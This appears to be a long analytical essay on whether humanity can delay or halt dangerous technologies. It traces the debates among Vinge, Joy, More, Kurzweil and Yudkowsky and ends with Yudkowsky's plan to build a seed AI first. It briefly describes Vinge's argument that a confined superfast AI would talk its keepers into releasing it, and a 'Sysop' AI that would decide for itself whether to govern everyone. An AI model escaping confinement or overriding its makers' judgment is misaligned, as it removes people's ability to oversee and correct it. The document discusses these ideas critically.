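Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns, and largely kept firearms out of Japanese life for around two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

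The case supports Dafoe's claim that competition eventually overrides local preferences, but it took two centuries to do so, far longer than the five or ten years at issue in an argument over delaying AI. Japan also gave way to ships that others had already built, so the case explains how a powerful technology spreads better than it explains why anyone had to develop it.

Dafoe's theory implies that competitive pressure should be strong when a technology confers a real advantage, rivals can reach one another, and losing has serious consequences. The sea, for example, protected Japan until steamships could cross it easily. Dafoe said that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that a more global culture has also changed the pressures on states, but that governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary. He thinks global coordination could restore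 choice almost completely, so that people could deploy AI they couldn't fully control only where, and to the extent that, it was safe.

He also described scaling laws as "our generation's Moore's law". These laws describe a regular decline in an AI model's prediction errors as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they use. But unlike Moore's law, which relates progress to the date, a scaling law relates it to the resources that go into a model, and does not predict when, or whether, anyone will pay for them.

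### One company stopping and all of them stopping

The evidence from the chip industry and from Dafoe supports the claim that if one company or country stops while its rivals carry on, the technology still advances. It does not show that the technology would advance if all of them stopped. Similarly, if one fishing boat stays in port, the others catch most of the fish it would have caught, but a closed season for the whole fleet can save the stock. Each captain can be right that his own restraint would be pointless, even though the captains together cause the overfishing.

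How many actors would have to stop depends on who could replace them and how quickly. In the memory-chip industry, this changed within a few years. While production was mainly American, delays at a few companies could hold back a whole generation of chips. After Japanese companies caught up, the same delays only made the American companies lose customers. An agreement among the leaders therefore has the most effect while they are few and far ahead.

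A joint halt would still be hard. Each participant might gain by cheating, a temptation that researchers try to measure with formal race models, and each would need a way to check on the others. People can reduce these practical obstacles through inspection and enforcement.

### Spending and local votes in 2026

In Kurzweil's own model, the growth of computing depends on how much people spend on it. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg count, puts the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. The total includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences, but spending on this scale is still new. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon,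 Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023 at $1.1 trillion.

Alphabet's spending commitments alone passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure of a year earlier. Such an abrupt rise reflects decisions by executives and boards more than a gradual accumulation of knowledge. Rivalry obviously influences those decisions. The analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026) that the industry was in "a game of leapfrog". Expectations influence them too. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the build-out to the early years of the company's cloud business, when it invested for years before demand caught up.

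If Alphabet alone cancelled all of its contracts, the five companies' $3 trillion in commitments would fall by a little under a third, and its competitors could take over some of the sites and chips. If all five cancelled, all of it would disappear, and few other buyers could replace it soon.

Stopping also becomes more expensive as contracts accumulate. Meta's commitments exceed $800 billion, and nearly half of that is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. This is the momentum that Thomas Hughes described in large technical systems. The companies chose to sign these contracts, but the contracts will limit what they can do later and make forecasts of continued growth in computing power more likely to come true.

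Expectations can also work against a trend. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. Oracle's cash flow turned negative earlier. It expects to return to positive cash flow by 2028, and until then plans to rely on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. Because such an expansion depends on outside money, lenders, suppliers and customers who came to doubt the forecast could make it false by withholding that money.

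Data centres also need land, electricity and often the consent of local residents. On 3 November 2026, voters in the United States sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on restricting their construction. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, a non-profit news organisation, reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

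Most of these voters were protecting their own towns, so the results are a poor measure of support for slowing AI. They do show that people can refuse one of the things AI needs. A town is in much the same position as a single company, because a developer it turns away can try the next town. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A willing town like Harwood can make up for a refusal elsewhere, but only for as much computing as its power lines can support.

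## Why the early futurists called restraint futile

No war or recession tested whether people could deliberately hold back computing. The early futurists addressed that question directly, especially in a dispute that began in 2000, and most concluded that people could not. Their reasons make up the futility argument, and few of those reasons depend on exponential growth.

### Vinge's case that nobody could stop it

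In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge allowed that the singularity might be impossible, but argued that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding one only lets someone else get it first.

Vinge's reason, that somebody else will get a forbidden technology first, does not fully support his conclusion that restraint is futile. It fits a world in which some governments forbid the technology and others don't. If every government is afraid of it, that somebody else must be a government that cheats or a private group that hides, and Vinge did not explain how either would succeed. A general who expects a weapon to kill his own side also gains nothing by getting it first. The best defence of Vinge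 is that he was writing about every advance in automation, and people fear only the last one. A better guidance system or translation program is useful in itself, so a government may fear the final result and still fund the next advance.

Vinge also used competition as an argument against safety measures. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines molecule by molecule, had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results from outside. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would talk itself free, since each of their days would give it more than 2,700 years to think. He argued that building rules into the machine would not help either, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave it less capable than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

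If this is right, competition prevents careful design as well as bans. Yet Vinge also thought that people, as the initiators, could set the starting conditions so that things went less badly. A builder can do that only if rivals leave enough time, and the builder could also use that time to delay building.

### What Joy proposed to give up

Bill Joy took up the subject after meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and reading part of his next book. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he accepted most of the forecast but disagreed with Kurzweil and Hans Moravec about what to do. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, which is 20 doublings in 30 years, and thought that would be enough for the robots the two men described.

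Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a tiny robot might copy itself. He also thought these technologies would require only knowledge, not the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required, so small groups would be able to cause mass destruction.

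Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and humanity's problems might follow the emigrants. Defensive shields seemed to him as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. Drexler's proposed immune system against rogue nanomachines might attack the living world it was meant to protect. The remaining option was to restrict development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy never listed the research he wanted to end, and his critics took him to mean whole fields.

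Joy drew opposite lessons from his two main precedents. He saw the atomic scientists as a warning because they had started their project for fear of a German bomb but carried on after Germany surrendered, which he attributed mainly to the momentum they had built up. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing international control of nuclear work. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy considered about 15 years too late.

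Joy's hopeful example was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. He argued that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them also helps its enemies get them. A treaty on biological weapons followed in 1972 and one on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

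Joy admitted that verification would be hard. He reasoned that the difficulty depends on how easily inspectors can tell forbidden work from legitimate work. This was easier for nuclear weapons, because tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure and military nuclear work was fairly separate from commercial work. The new technologies belonged mostly to companies that expected to profit from them. Inspectors would therefore need unprecedented access to laboratories and computer networks, and companies would need new legal protection for their trade secrets before letting inspectors in. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

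The Register (2000), a technology news site, thought the inspection scheme impractical but liked the idea about intellectual property. Joy wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, which was a poor model because that treaty has no inspectors. Joy himself told the journalist John Markoff (2000) that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world.

### Whether everyone could agree

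Some of Joy's critics dismissed the danger. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. Kurzweil and Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, took the danger seriously but criticized the remedy Joy proposed.

More replied within two months, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero", arguing that six billion people would not give up technologies that offered them cures, wealth and military power. States had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that are harder to detect.

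This is a political judgement, and More would have had the same reasons for it if computers had stopped improving in 1999. He also counts too many people. Almost none of the six billion could have built a nanomachine or an intelligent computer, so an agreement needs to include only the states and companies that can. Joy could not rely much on this argument, however, because he expected small groups to be able to build them soon.

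In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil wrote that in a competitive environment, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. As with the chip makers, this is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to reject a joint halt. A joint halt would still deprive every country of the new medicines and products.

Kurzweil used the trend to support one claim, that nanotechnology is not a separate field that anyone could abandon. He called it the inevitable result of miniaturisation, which hundreds of projects pursue for different reasons. In his 2003 evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he estimated that the parts of machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part 1,000 nanometres wide shrinks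 below 100 nanometres, a common threshold for nanotechnology, in about 13 years, even if its makers are not pursuing nanotechnology.

If Kurzweil's figures are right, a ban on small parts would have to cover most of industry. But Joy feared machines that copy themselves, and smaller parts won't produce those unless somebody designs them.

### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Kurzweil told the committee that abandoning nanotechnology would mean abandoning nearly all technology, and that only a totalitarian state like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could do this. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he wrote that stopping the three technologies was not feasible, "at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". He made the same kind of argument in 2001 when he spoke of having to repeal capitalism. Max More also thought that adding coercion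 would turn Joy's utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

These statements describe what people would have to give up for restraint, but they don't show that restraint is impossible. Most people would refuse to accept a totalitarian government in exchange for safety, and they may be right, but that would be a choice. How much they would have to give up also depends on what the ban covers. Ending all miniaturisation might well require a police state, but inspecting a few very large computing centres would not.

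The falling price of computing does support the futurists here, though they made little use of it. Suppose a dangerous project costs $1 billion today, mostly for computing, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. After 20 years, the same project would cost about $1 million. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone who could raise that much, rather than a few governments and large companies. A permanent ban therefore gets harder to enforce every year unless it also slows the improvement of computers.

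### Whether partial restraint is worse than none

More had a stronger argument against partial agreements. If careful people stop and reckless people do not, the reckless end up with the most powerful technology. He compared unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament and concluded that open societies should develop the technology faster, to have defences ready against attacks and accidents elsewhere. Kurzweil agreed that broad bans would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only ones with the expertise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build benevolent AI first extended this reasoning.

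Kurzweil's main evidence was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers built defences, and Kurzweil estimated the damage at less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He thought the defenders succeeded because knowledge about viruses was widely available, and that restricting it would have slowed the defenders down. He added that people would respond far more vigorously to something that could kill millions.

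He was less confident about biology. He told the House committee that a company developing an antiviral drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while a bioterrorist doesn't. He proposed loosening the rules and spending much more on defence. Another weakness in the comparison with software is that a dead patient can't be restored from a backup, as a damaged computer can.

The argument about disarming the responsible also assumes that the main danger comes from malicious people. But Joy also feared laboratory accidents, and More himself worried about "runaway" AI. Partial restraint does some good against accidents, because each careful laboratory that stops leaves one fewer place where an accident could happen. Whether this benefit outweighs the loss of defences depends on the technology, and neither man tried to compare the two.

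A field driven underground would also advance more slowly. In Kurzweil's own model of computing, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so a field with a hundredth of the money would progress at a hundredth of the rate. Any underground researchers who had relied on published results would lose those too. Joy found this reasoning in the decision on biological weapons, where the careful country's research was a danger because others could copy it.

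### Whether restraint would be wrong even if it worked

More's last objection was ethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may win an infinite reward. Giving up a few technologies similarly looks sensible if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the risk of extinction. More expected partial relinquishment to increase the risk, and he thought the sacrifice would be enormous. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, and he argued that people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies could cure.

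Around 2000, about 50 million people died each year out of 6 billion. Suppose, very generously, that the new technologies would end all death on the day they arrived. A year's delay would then mean about 50 million more deaths. Counting only people already alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 50 million divided by 6 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points.

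That is small compared with the risk estimates people were making. Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at at least 30 per cent, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". On Leslie's figure, a year's delay would have to remove only about one thirty-sixth of the danger. More and Joy's real disagreement was over whether delay would reduce the danger or increase it.

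More went further, arguing that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. He thought survival alone was not enough, and he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to exceed human limits. A reader who does not share those values has no reason to accept his conclusion. The objection also does not depend on the inevitability claim, and it fits poorly with that claim, because there would be no need to argue that relinquishment is wrong if it were impossible.

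### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil supported some restraint. He distinguished between giving up all technology, a position he attributed to Theodore Kaczynski (the Unabomber), giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, and giving up particular dangerous designs. He supported the last, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and described his dispute with Joy as one about "granularity".

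One of his examples was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute, under which engineers would agree not to build machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. Another was a ban on machines that carry the full instructions for copying themselves. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed an alternative design, the broadcast architecture, in which a machine would have the equipment to make a copy but need to get the instructions from a secure central server each time. Copying would stop if the server stopped sending them. Ordinary living cells cannot work this way because they contain their own DNA.

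Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he acknowledged the conflict with privacy. His alternative to Joy's inspections would therefore also need some intrusive monitoring.

By accepting these limits, Kurzweil conceded that people can prevent some technologies from being developed. A machine that carries its own instructions would presumably be more convenient than one that waits for a server, so a manufacturer who ignored the rule requiring a server might gain an advantage. Vinge's argument implies that somebody would ignore it, but Kurzweil still thought the rule worth having. He also quoted with approval Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. Taken literally, that claim would rule out fine-grained relinquishment.

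As More pointed out, reckless developers would refuse even narrow limits. The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that a narrow limit hardly hinders responsible engineers, so most would comply and remain free to work on defences against those who do not. But this works only if engineers can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest. Self-replication can be separated from most of nanotechnology. The equivalent for AI is much less clear, because the ability to outthink people is both the danger and a large part of the commercial appeal.

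Five years after their dispute, Kurzweil and Joy jointly criticised the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. American scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the government had put its full genome in an online database. *A recipe for destruction* (2005), their article for the *New York Times*, called this "extremely foolish". They wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, with the complete sequence available only to researchers who could give security assurances. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Two years earlier, Kurzweil had argued that openness was what had kept computer viruses under control, but he now wanted limits on a particular piece of knowledge.

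### Bans and delays

Vinge, Kurzweil and More argued mainly against a permanent, worldwide ban. Such a ban fails if even one group ever evades it, whereas a delay only has to last until it has served its purpose.

A ten-year ban is much more likely to hold than a permanent one, even when enforcement is mediocre. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that some hidden project succeeds. A ban then has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving for ten years and about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving for a century. A permanent ban will almost certainly fail eventually, but at that rate it will last 20 years on average. Falling costs would raise the yearly risk over time, which hurts a long ban more than a short one.

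Vinge's remark that somebody else will get the technology first doesn't address how soon they will get it. "Economic suicide" is also a strange description of a one- or two-year pause that competitors share. The objections that do apply to delay are More's, about lives lost in the meantime, and Kurzweil's, about defences. If a delay holds back protective research as much as dangerous research, the world may be no safer at the end of it.

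In 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Kurzweil declined to sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he called the criterion too vague to be practical and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He preferred to address the signers' safety concerns "in a more tailored way", much as he had preferred narrow limits to Joy's broad ones. His warning about falling behind would not apply to a pause that began only after all the leading developers had agreed and could check on each other, though they would still have to define "more powerful than GPT-4".

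## The Singularity Institute's plan to build benevolent AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge and More that nobody could stop people from developing dangerous technologies. But he thought a small group could change the order in which those technologies arrived, and he wanted smarter-than-human AI to come before the molecular weapons he expected. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he published at 20, describes how to do this and includes target dates, a budget and precautions in case governments interfered.

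Yudkowsky called the plan "an interventionist timeline", meaning it described how to change the future instead of predicting it. The plan would succeed if it produced at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and fail if any event killed all intelligent life in the solar system.

His method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He doubted that a private team could write one fast enough, so he wanted volunteers to develop the basic software in the open and companies to build an industry on it, as they had done with the web. The first products would help programmers write and debug code. They would earn money and give the AI practice with source code, which it would need to improve itself. He estimated that about $100,000 would get the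 project started and that it needed $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years.

Unlike Kurzweil, Yudkowsky did not assume that computing would keep improving by itself. He noted that the cost of a chip factory kept doubling, so chip makers would need strong demand to pay for new ones. He worried that people were starting to wonder whether they needed the fastest new machine. He therefore wanted his movement to protect Moore's law by encouraging software that used enormous amounts of computing power.

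### Current Rate No Singularity

To decide which technology to accelerate, Yudkowsky used a measure he called "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS), the date on which a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace and no other breakthrough came first. The CRNS date for AI, for example, excludes the effect of the very fast computers that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology might supply.

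In 1995, *Wired* quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky combined this with other experts' guesses and estimated a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2012. After reports of technical breakthroughs and large new investments, he moved the 50 per cent date to 2010 or earlier. His estimates were 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

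On these dates, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI. To build AI by 2010, researchers would have to work at twice the current pace. To finish by 2005, which Yudkowsky preferred, they would have to work at four times the current pace. Uploading would need four times the current pace even to arrive by 2010, and he thought it was much harder to speed up. He therefore chose AI and set a target of 2005 to 2010, which he said was a deadline and not the most likely date.

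The measure depends on people being able to change the pace of a technology. Yudkowsky planned to speed up AI but treated nanotechnology as a fixed deadline. Yet he had moved the nanotechnology date earlier, partly because of new investment. If more investment brings the date closer, less should push it back, and delaying nanotechnology by ten years would have closed the gap as well as developing AI ten years sooner.

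### The forecast of nanotechnological war

The deadline mattered because Yudkowsky expected the unaltered future to end with "the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He thought powerful organisations would develop nanoweapons as fast as they could, try to keep rivals from getting them, and immediately use them for blackmail or attack. Others would try to seize the weapons or hack into them. He thought nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that even the prospect of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war.

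This forecast is the weakest part of the plan, although the plan's urgency depends on it. Yudkowsky admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what people could do with it at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He also found it hard to imagine how governments would react.

In March 1999 he nevertheless gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, and predicted nanotechnological war before 2015 and AI, realistically, in 2020. Den Otter (1999), a member of the Extropians' mailing list, quoted this estimate in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* but concluded instead that some people could survive by leaving in a spacecraft.

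Yudkowsky's plan had similar fallbacks. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted people to have designs ready for space stations that could support a self-sustaining population. He also suggested storing a record of AI research where it would survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia. He thought the most effective fallback was to design a crude seed AI in advance and run it as soon as somebody built a molecular computer, hoping raw computing power would make up for the AI's lack of intelligence.

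This kind of nanotechnology had not arrived by 2020, the end of the period in which he had given it a 95 per cent chance of arriving. A group that rushed out a risky AI to meet the 2010 deadline would have taken that risk to avoid a danger that did not yet exist.

### Choosing between two actions

Yudkowsky used the word "navigation" for the skill of choosing between possible futures. A navigator estimates how each action changes the probability of each future, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, and picks the action with the highest total. The size of the change in probability matters, so an unlikely future can still be worth working for.

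Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions. Action A1 leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to a singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Action A2 leads to war with a probability of 20 per cent and to a singularity with a probability of 45 per cent. He did not say how much each future was worth. Let S be the value of a singularity and W the harm of a war, and count any other future as zero:

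Value of A1 = 0.50S − 0.30W

Value of A2 = 0.45S − 0.20W

A2 lowers the chance of a singularity by five percentage points and the chance of a war by ten. It is therefore better than A1 if the harm of a war is more than half the value of a singularity (S). If the two are equal, A1 is worth 0.20S and A2 is worth 0.25S. Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was not to lose permanently, so he would presumably have chosen A2.

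A treaty that slowed both nanotechnology and AI might change the odds in the same way as A2 and would then be worth pursuing under the same formula, so the formula is not in itself an argument for speed. Yudkowsky doubted treaties because of his view of what people can agree on and enforce.

The two futures in the example leave a 20 per cent chance under A1, and a 35 per cent chance under A2, that neither a war nor a singularity happens. If people in such a future are alive and can try again, that future should have some value, which favours A2. If it is worth more than a third as much as a singularity, A2 is better even if the war does no harm.

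Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere in the plan that if intelligence survived in the solar system, there would be a singularity "sooner or later". That suggests that futures in which nothing decisive has happened yet are very valuable. But he also thought this state could not last, because people would eventually either destroy themselves or invent better minds. The value of waiting therefore depends on how dangerous each extra year is, and he had little evidence about that.

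He never used the arithmetic itself, and thought that estimates within a factor of ten were enough to give clear advice. If small changes in the assumptions would reverse the advice, he considered navigation the wrong tool for the decision. His own example is doubtful by that standard, since modest changes to its probabilities would change the answer.

### The rule that someone will

The plan's claim of inevitability came from one of its rules. Yudkowsky's advice for dealing with a large group of people was to "assume that at least one will take the undesirable action you're worried about". If 1,000 people can each build a weapon, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is about 99.996 per cent. For ten people it is under 10 per cent. The rule is therefore sound for a technology that thousands of people can develop alone, but much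 weaker for one that only a few large organisations can afford, and it does not predict when anyone will act.

He applied the same rule to ideas, and thought the safest path was one on which almost nobody outside a circle of technology enthusiasts heard about the singularity or believed in it. He raised the ethical problem of leaving ordinary people out, then called it "somewhat moot" because somebody would spread the idea anyway. In *The next 100 months*, a mailing-list message from late 1999, he imagined a molecular assembler secretly copying itself throughout the atmosphere in the morning and the singularity happening across the planet at two in the afternoon, with "no time to panic". He added that this was how people ought to run things.

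He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue. He expected smaller obstacles, such as bans on government funding, but still wanted his colleagues to be ready to fight regulation, and to evade it if they lost. He wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. If necessary, they could go underground and develop the software anonymously, using encryption to protect their identities. He saw a slight chance that this readiness would prevent a ban, because legislators would realise that a ban would only send the project abroad.

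Vinge had argued that a ban merely lets someone else get the technology first, and Yudkowsky was planning to be that someone else. Whether a ban on AI could work depended partly on whether people like him would obey it, so when he claimed that somebody would evade one, he was partly stating his own intentions. The claim could still be true, since regulators have to reckon with determined people, but it described a choice that he and his colleagues could have made differently.

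### From any singularity to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name. Five weeks later he marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a private research team might be able to build a seed AI with far fewer resources, without an open-source project or a new industry. He kept the old strategy in reserve in case the problem proved harder.

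His view of the goal also changed. In the plan he had written that people could not afford to be "picky" about what kind of singularity they got. The institute's first official mission was narrower: to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to have, and to keep, benevolent goals. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how such a system might work. Yudkowsky now counted AI among the dangers, and wrote that most forms of unfriendly AI would threaten humanity with extinction.

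This change alters the choice between A1 and A2. If half of all singularities turn out as badly as a nanotechnological war, A1 has a 55 per cent chance of disaster and a 25 per cent chance of success, while A2 has a 42.5 per cent chance of disaster and a 22.5 per cent chance of success. A2 is now better if the harm of a disaster is more than one fifth of the value of a success, whereas the threshold before was one half. The more dangerous AI is, the less sense it makes to accept other risks to get it sooner.

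Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come first because, he argued, it was the only powerful new technology that people could give a conscience. A Friendly AI could help control nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to reduce the danger from AI. This is a reasonable argument for facing AI before nanotechnology, provided that both are coming and that the first AI is friendly.

Yudkowsky also expected a project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly, an estimate he presented as a prediction of his own theory. If so, safety would add at most a tenth to the work, and a careful team could still win a race against a careless one. If safety took as much work as everything else, the careful team would need twice as many hours and would probably lose to any equally skilled rival that ignored safety. The build-first plan therefore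 relied heavily on his estimate.

Being first would not be enough if others could build a dangerous AI later. Yudkowsky compared a series of independently built AIs to a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps turning cards will eventually reach the ace of spades. He thought the first Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. It would let people do as they liked but stop them from attacking others or creating minds to torture. He stressed that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether this was a good idea.

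Kurzweil had objected that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban on technology. Yudkowsky's alternative also required an authority that could watch everyone and that nobody could resist. This troubled him less because he thought people abuse power for evolved reasons that a machine need not share.

### Moore's law as a reason not to wait

Yudkowsky made more use of the falling price of computing than Kurzweil or More had. He reasoned that as computing power rises, building an AI takes less cleverness, because developers can replace understanding with brute force, but making it friendly takes just as much, because that is a design problem. When AI first becomes possible, only the best researchers can build it, and they are also the people most likely to understand the danger. As computers improve, weaker teams can build it, then any good programmer, and eventually, he thought,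 somebody could create one by accident.

Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to build Friendly AI shortly after AI first becomes possible, and that delaying research on it would not make the problem easier. The second claim is doubtful. More computing power may not help anyone design a benevolent AI, but more years of research might, and Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory "with time and experience". A delay would therefore give researchers longer to solve the safety problem, though it would also let more people attempt the dangerous project, which is the effect he mostly considers.

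The same reasoning led him to reject Joy's proposal of relinquishment. He said Joy's use of the word "we" assumed a social unity that humanity did not have. If most countries banned AI, he argued, Moore's law would continue and bring AI within reach of a country outside the agreement, then a small faction, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He would not believe anyone who claimed to be able to stop Moore's law until they had persuaded the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

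Yet he conceded that restraint could have some effect. He thought a strong enough public backlash might keep human cloning rare, secretive and expensive. That would be enough for a ban on cloning to succeed, but a ban on AI fails if anyone builds it once. Even for AI, he wrote that relinquishment would make sense if a few years' delay were worth letting a state or faction outside the agreement build it first. He plainly thought it was not, but judging relinquishment not worthwhile is a weaker claim than his statement that he could see no possible means of achieving it.

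Yudkowsky also suspected that fear led people to choose badly. They might prefer a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction to a plan with a certain 20 per cent risk. The first plan carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent, so the second is much better. But this conclusion depends on the 5 per cent figure. If the first plan had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding all risk, its total risk would be 18 per cent, slightly better than the second plan's 20 per cent.

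His case against regulation was more practical. An inspector can easily check whether a nanomachine encrypts its own blueprint, as Foresight's guidelines recommended, but it is harder to check whether an AI's goals will stay benevolent as it rewrites itself. He compared a rule requiring benevolent goals to a law requiring modular code, which would lead bad programmers to write code that only looked modular. He also pointed out that a review board helps only if at least one of the leading projects is less competent than the board. He preferred to rely on informal pressure from other researchers and the hope that the most advanced projects would have the best people.

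That left "selective support", which meant picking the technology one likes and trying to speed it up. It was attractive because it works on any scale, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal of differential technological development includes the same idea, but also recommends slowing down dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky mainly kept the idea of speeding up favored technologies, which required no government action.

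### Second thoughts

Yudkowsky later became dissatisfied with these arguments. In September 2008 he published a series of autobiographical essays about how he had gone wrong. *Raised in Technophilia* opens with his father's saying that under the present system of government, cars would have been outlawed to protect the saddle industry. He had quoted it in the plan to support his view that people who wanted to slow technology always turned out to be wrong. In the essay, he used it to explain how he had acquired that view, growing up in a world where the good side and the bad side seemed easy to tell apart.

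Yudkowsky's worst mistake was to assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and act on it. If that were true, any singularity would probably be a good one, and there would be little reason to prefer one kind over another. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done if they had worked. He had treated nanotechnology as a threat to everyone while planning to release something that might have been just as dangerous.

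The mistake is a problem for any build-first plan, because such plans depend on the builders knowing that their own version is safe, and Yudkowsky was wrong despite being sincere and well-meaning. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. It also acknowledges that he has probably thought about the risks of AI more than anyone else and developed many of the original arguments. His change of mind counts in his favour, but it came more than two years after he helped found an institute to build the machine.

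The institute became less certain about both the date and the method. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that they could not be very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades. They suspected it needed new insights in software and would not simply follow from Moore's law. They also rejected fatalism, since there would be "no point in trying to intervene" if the outcome were already fixed.

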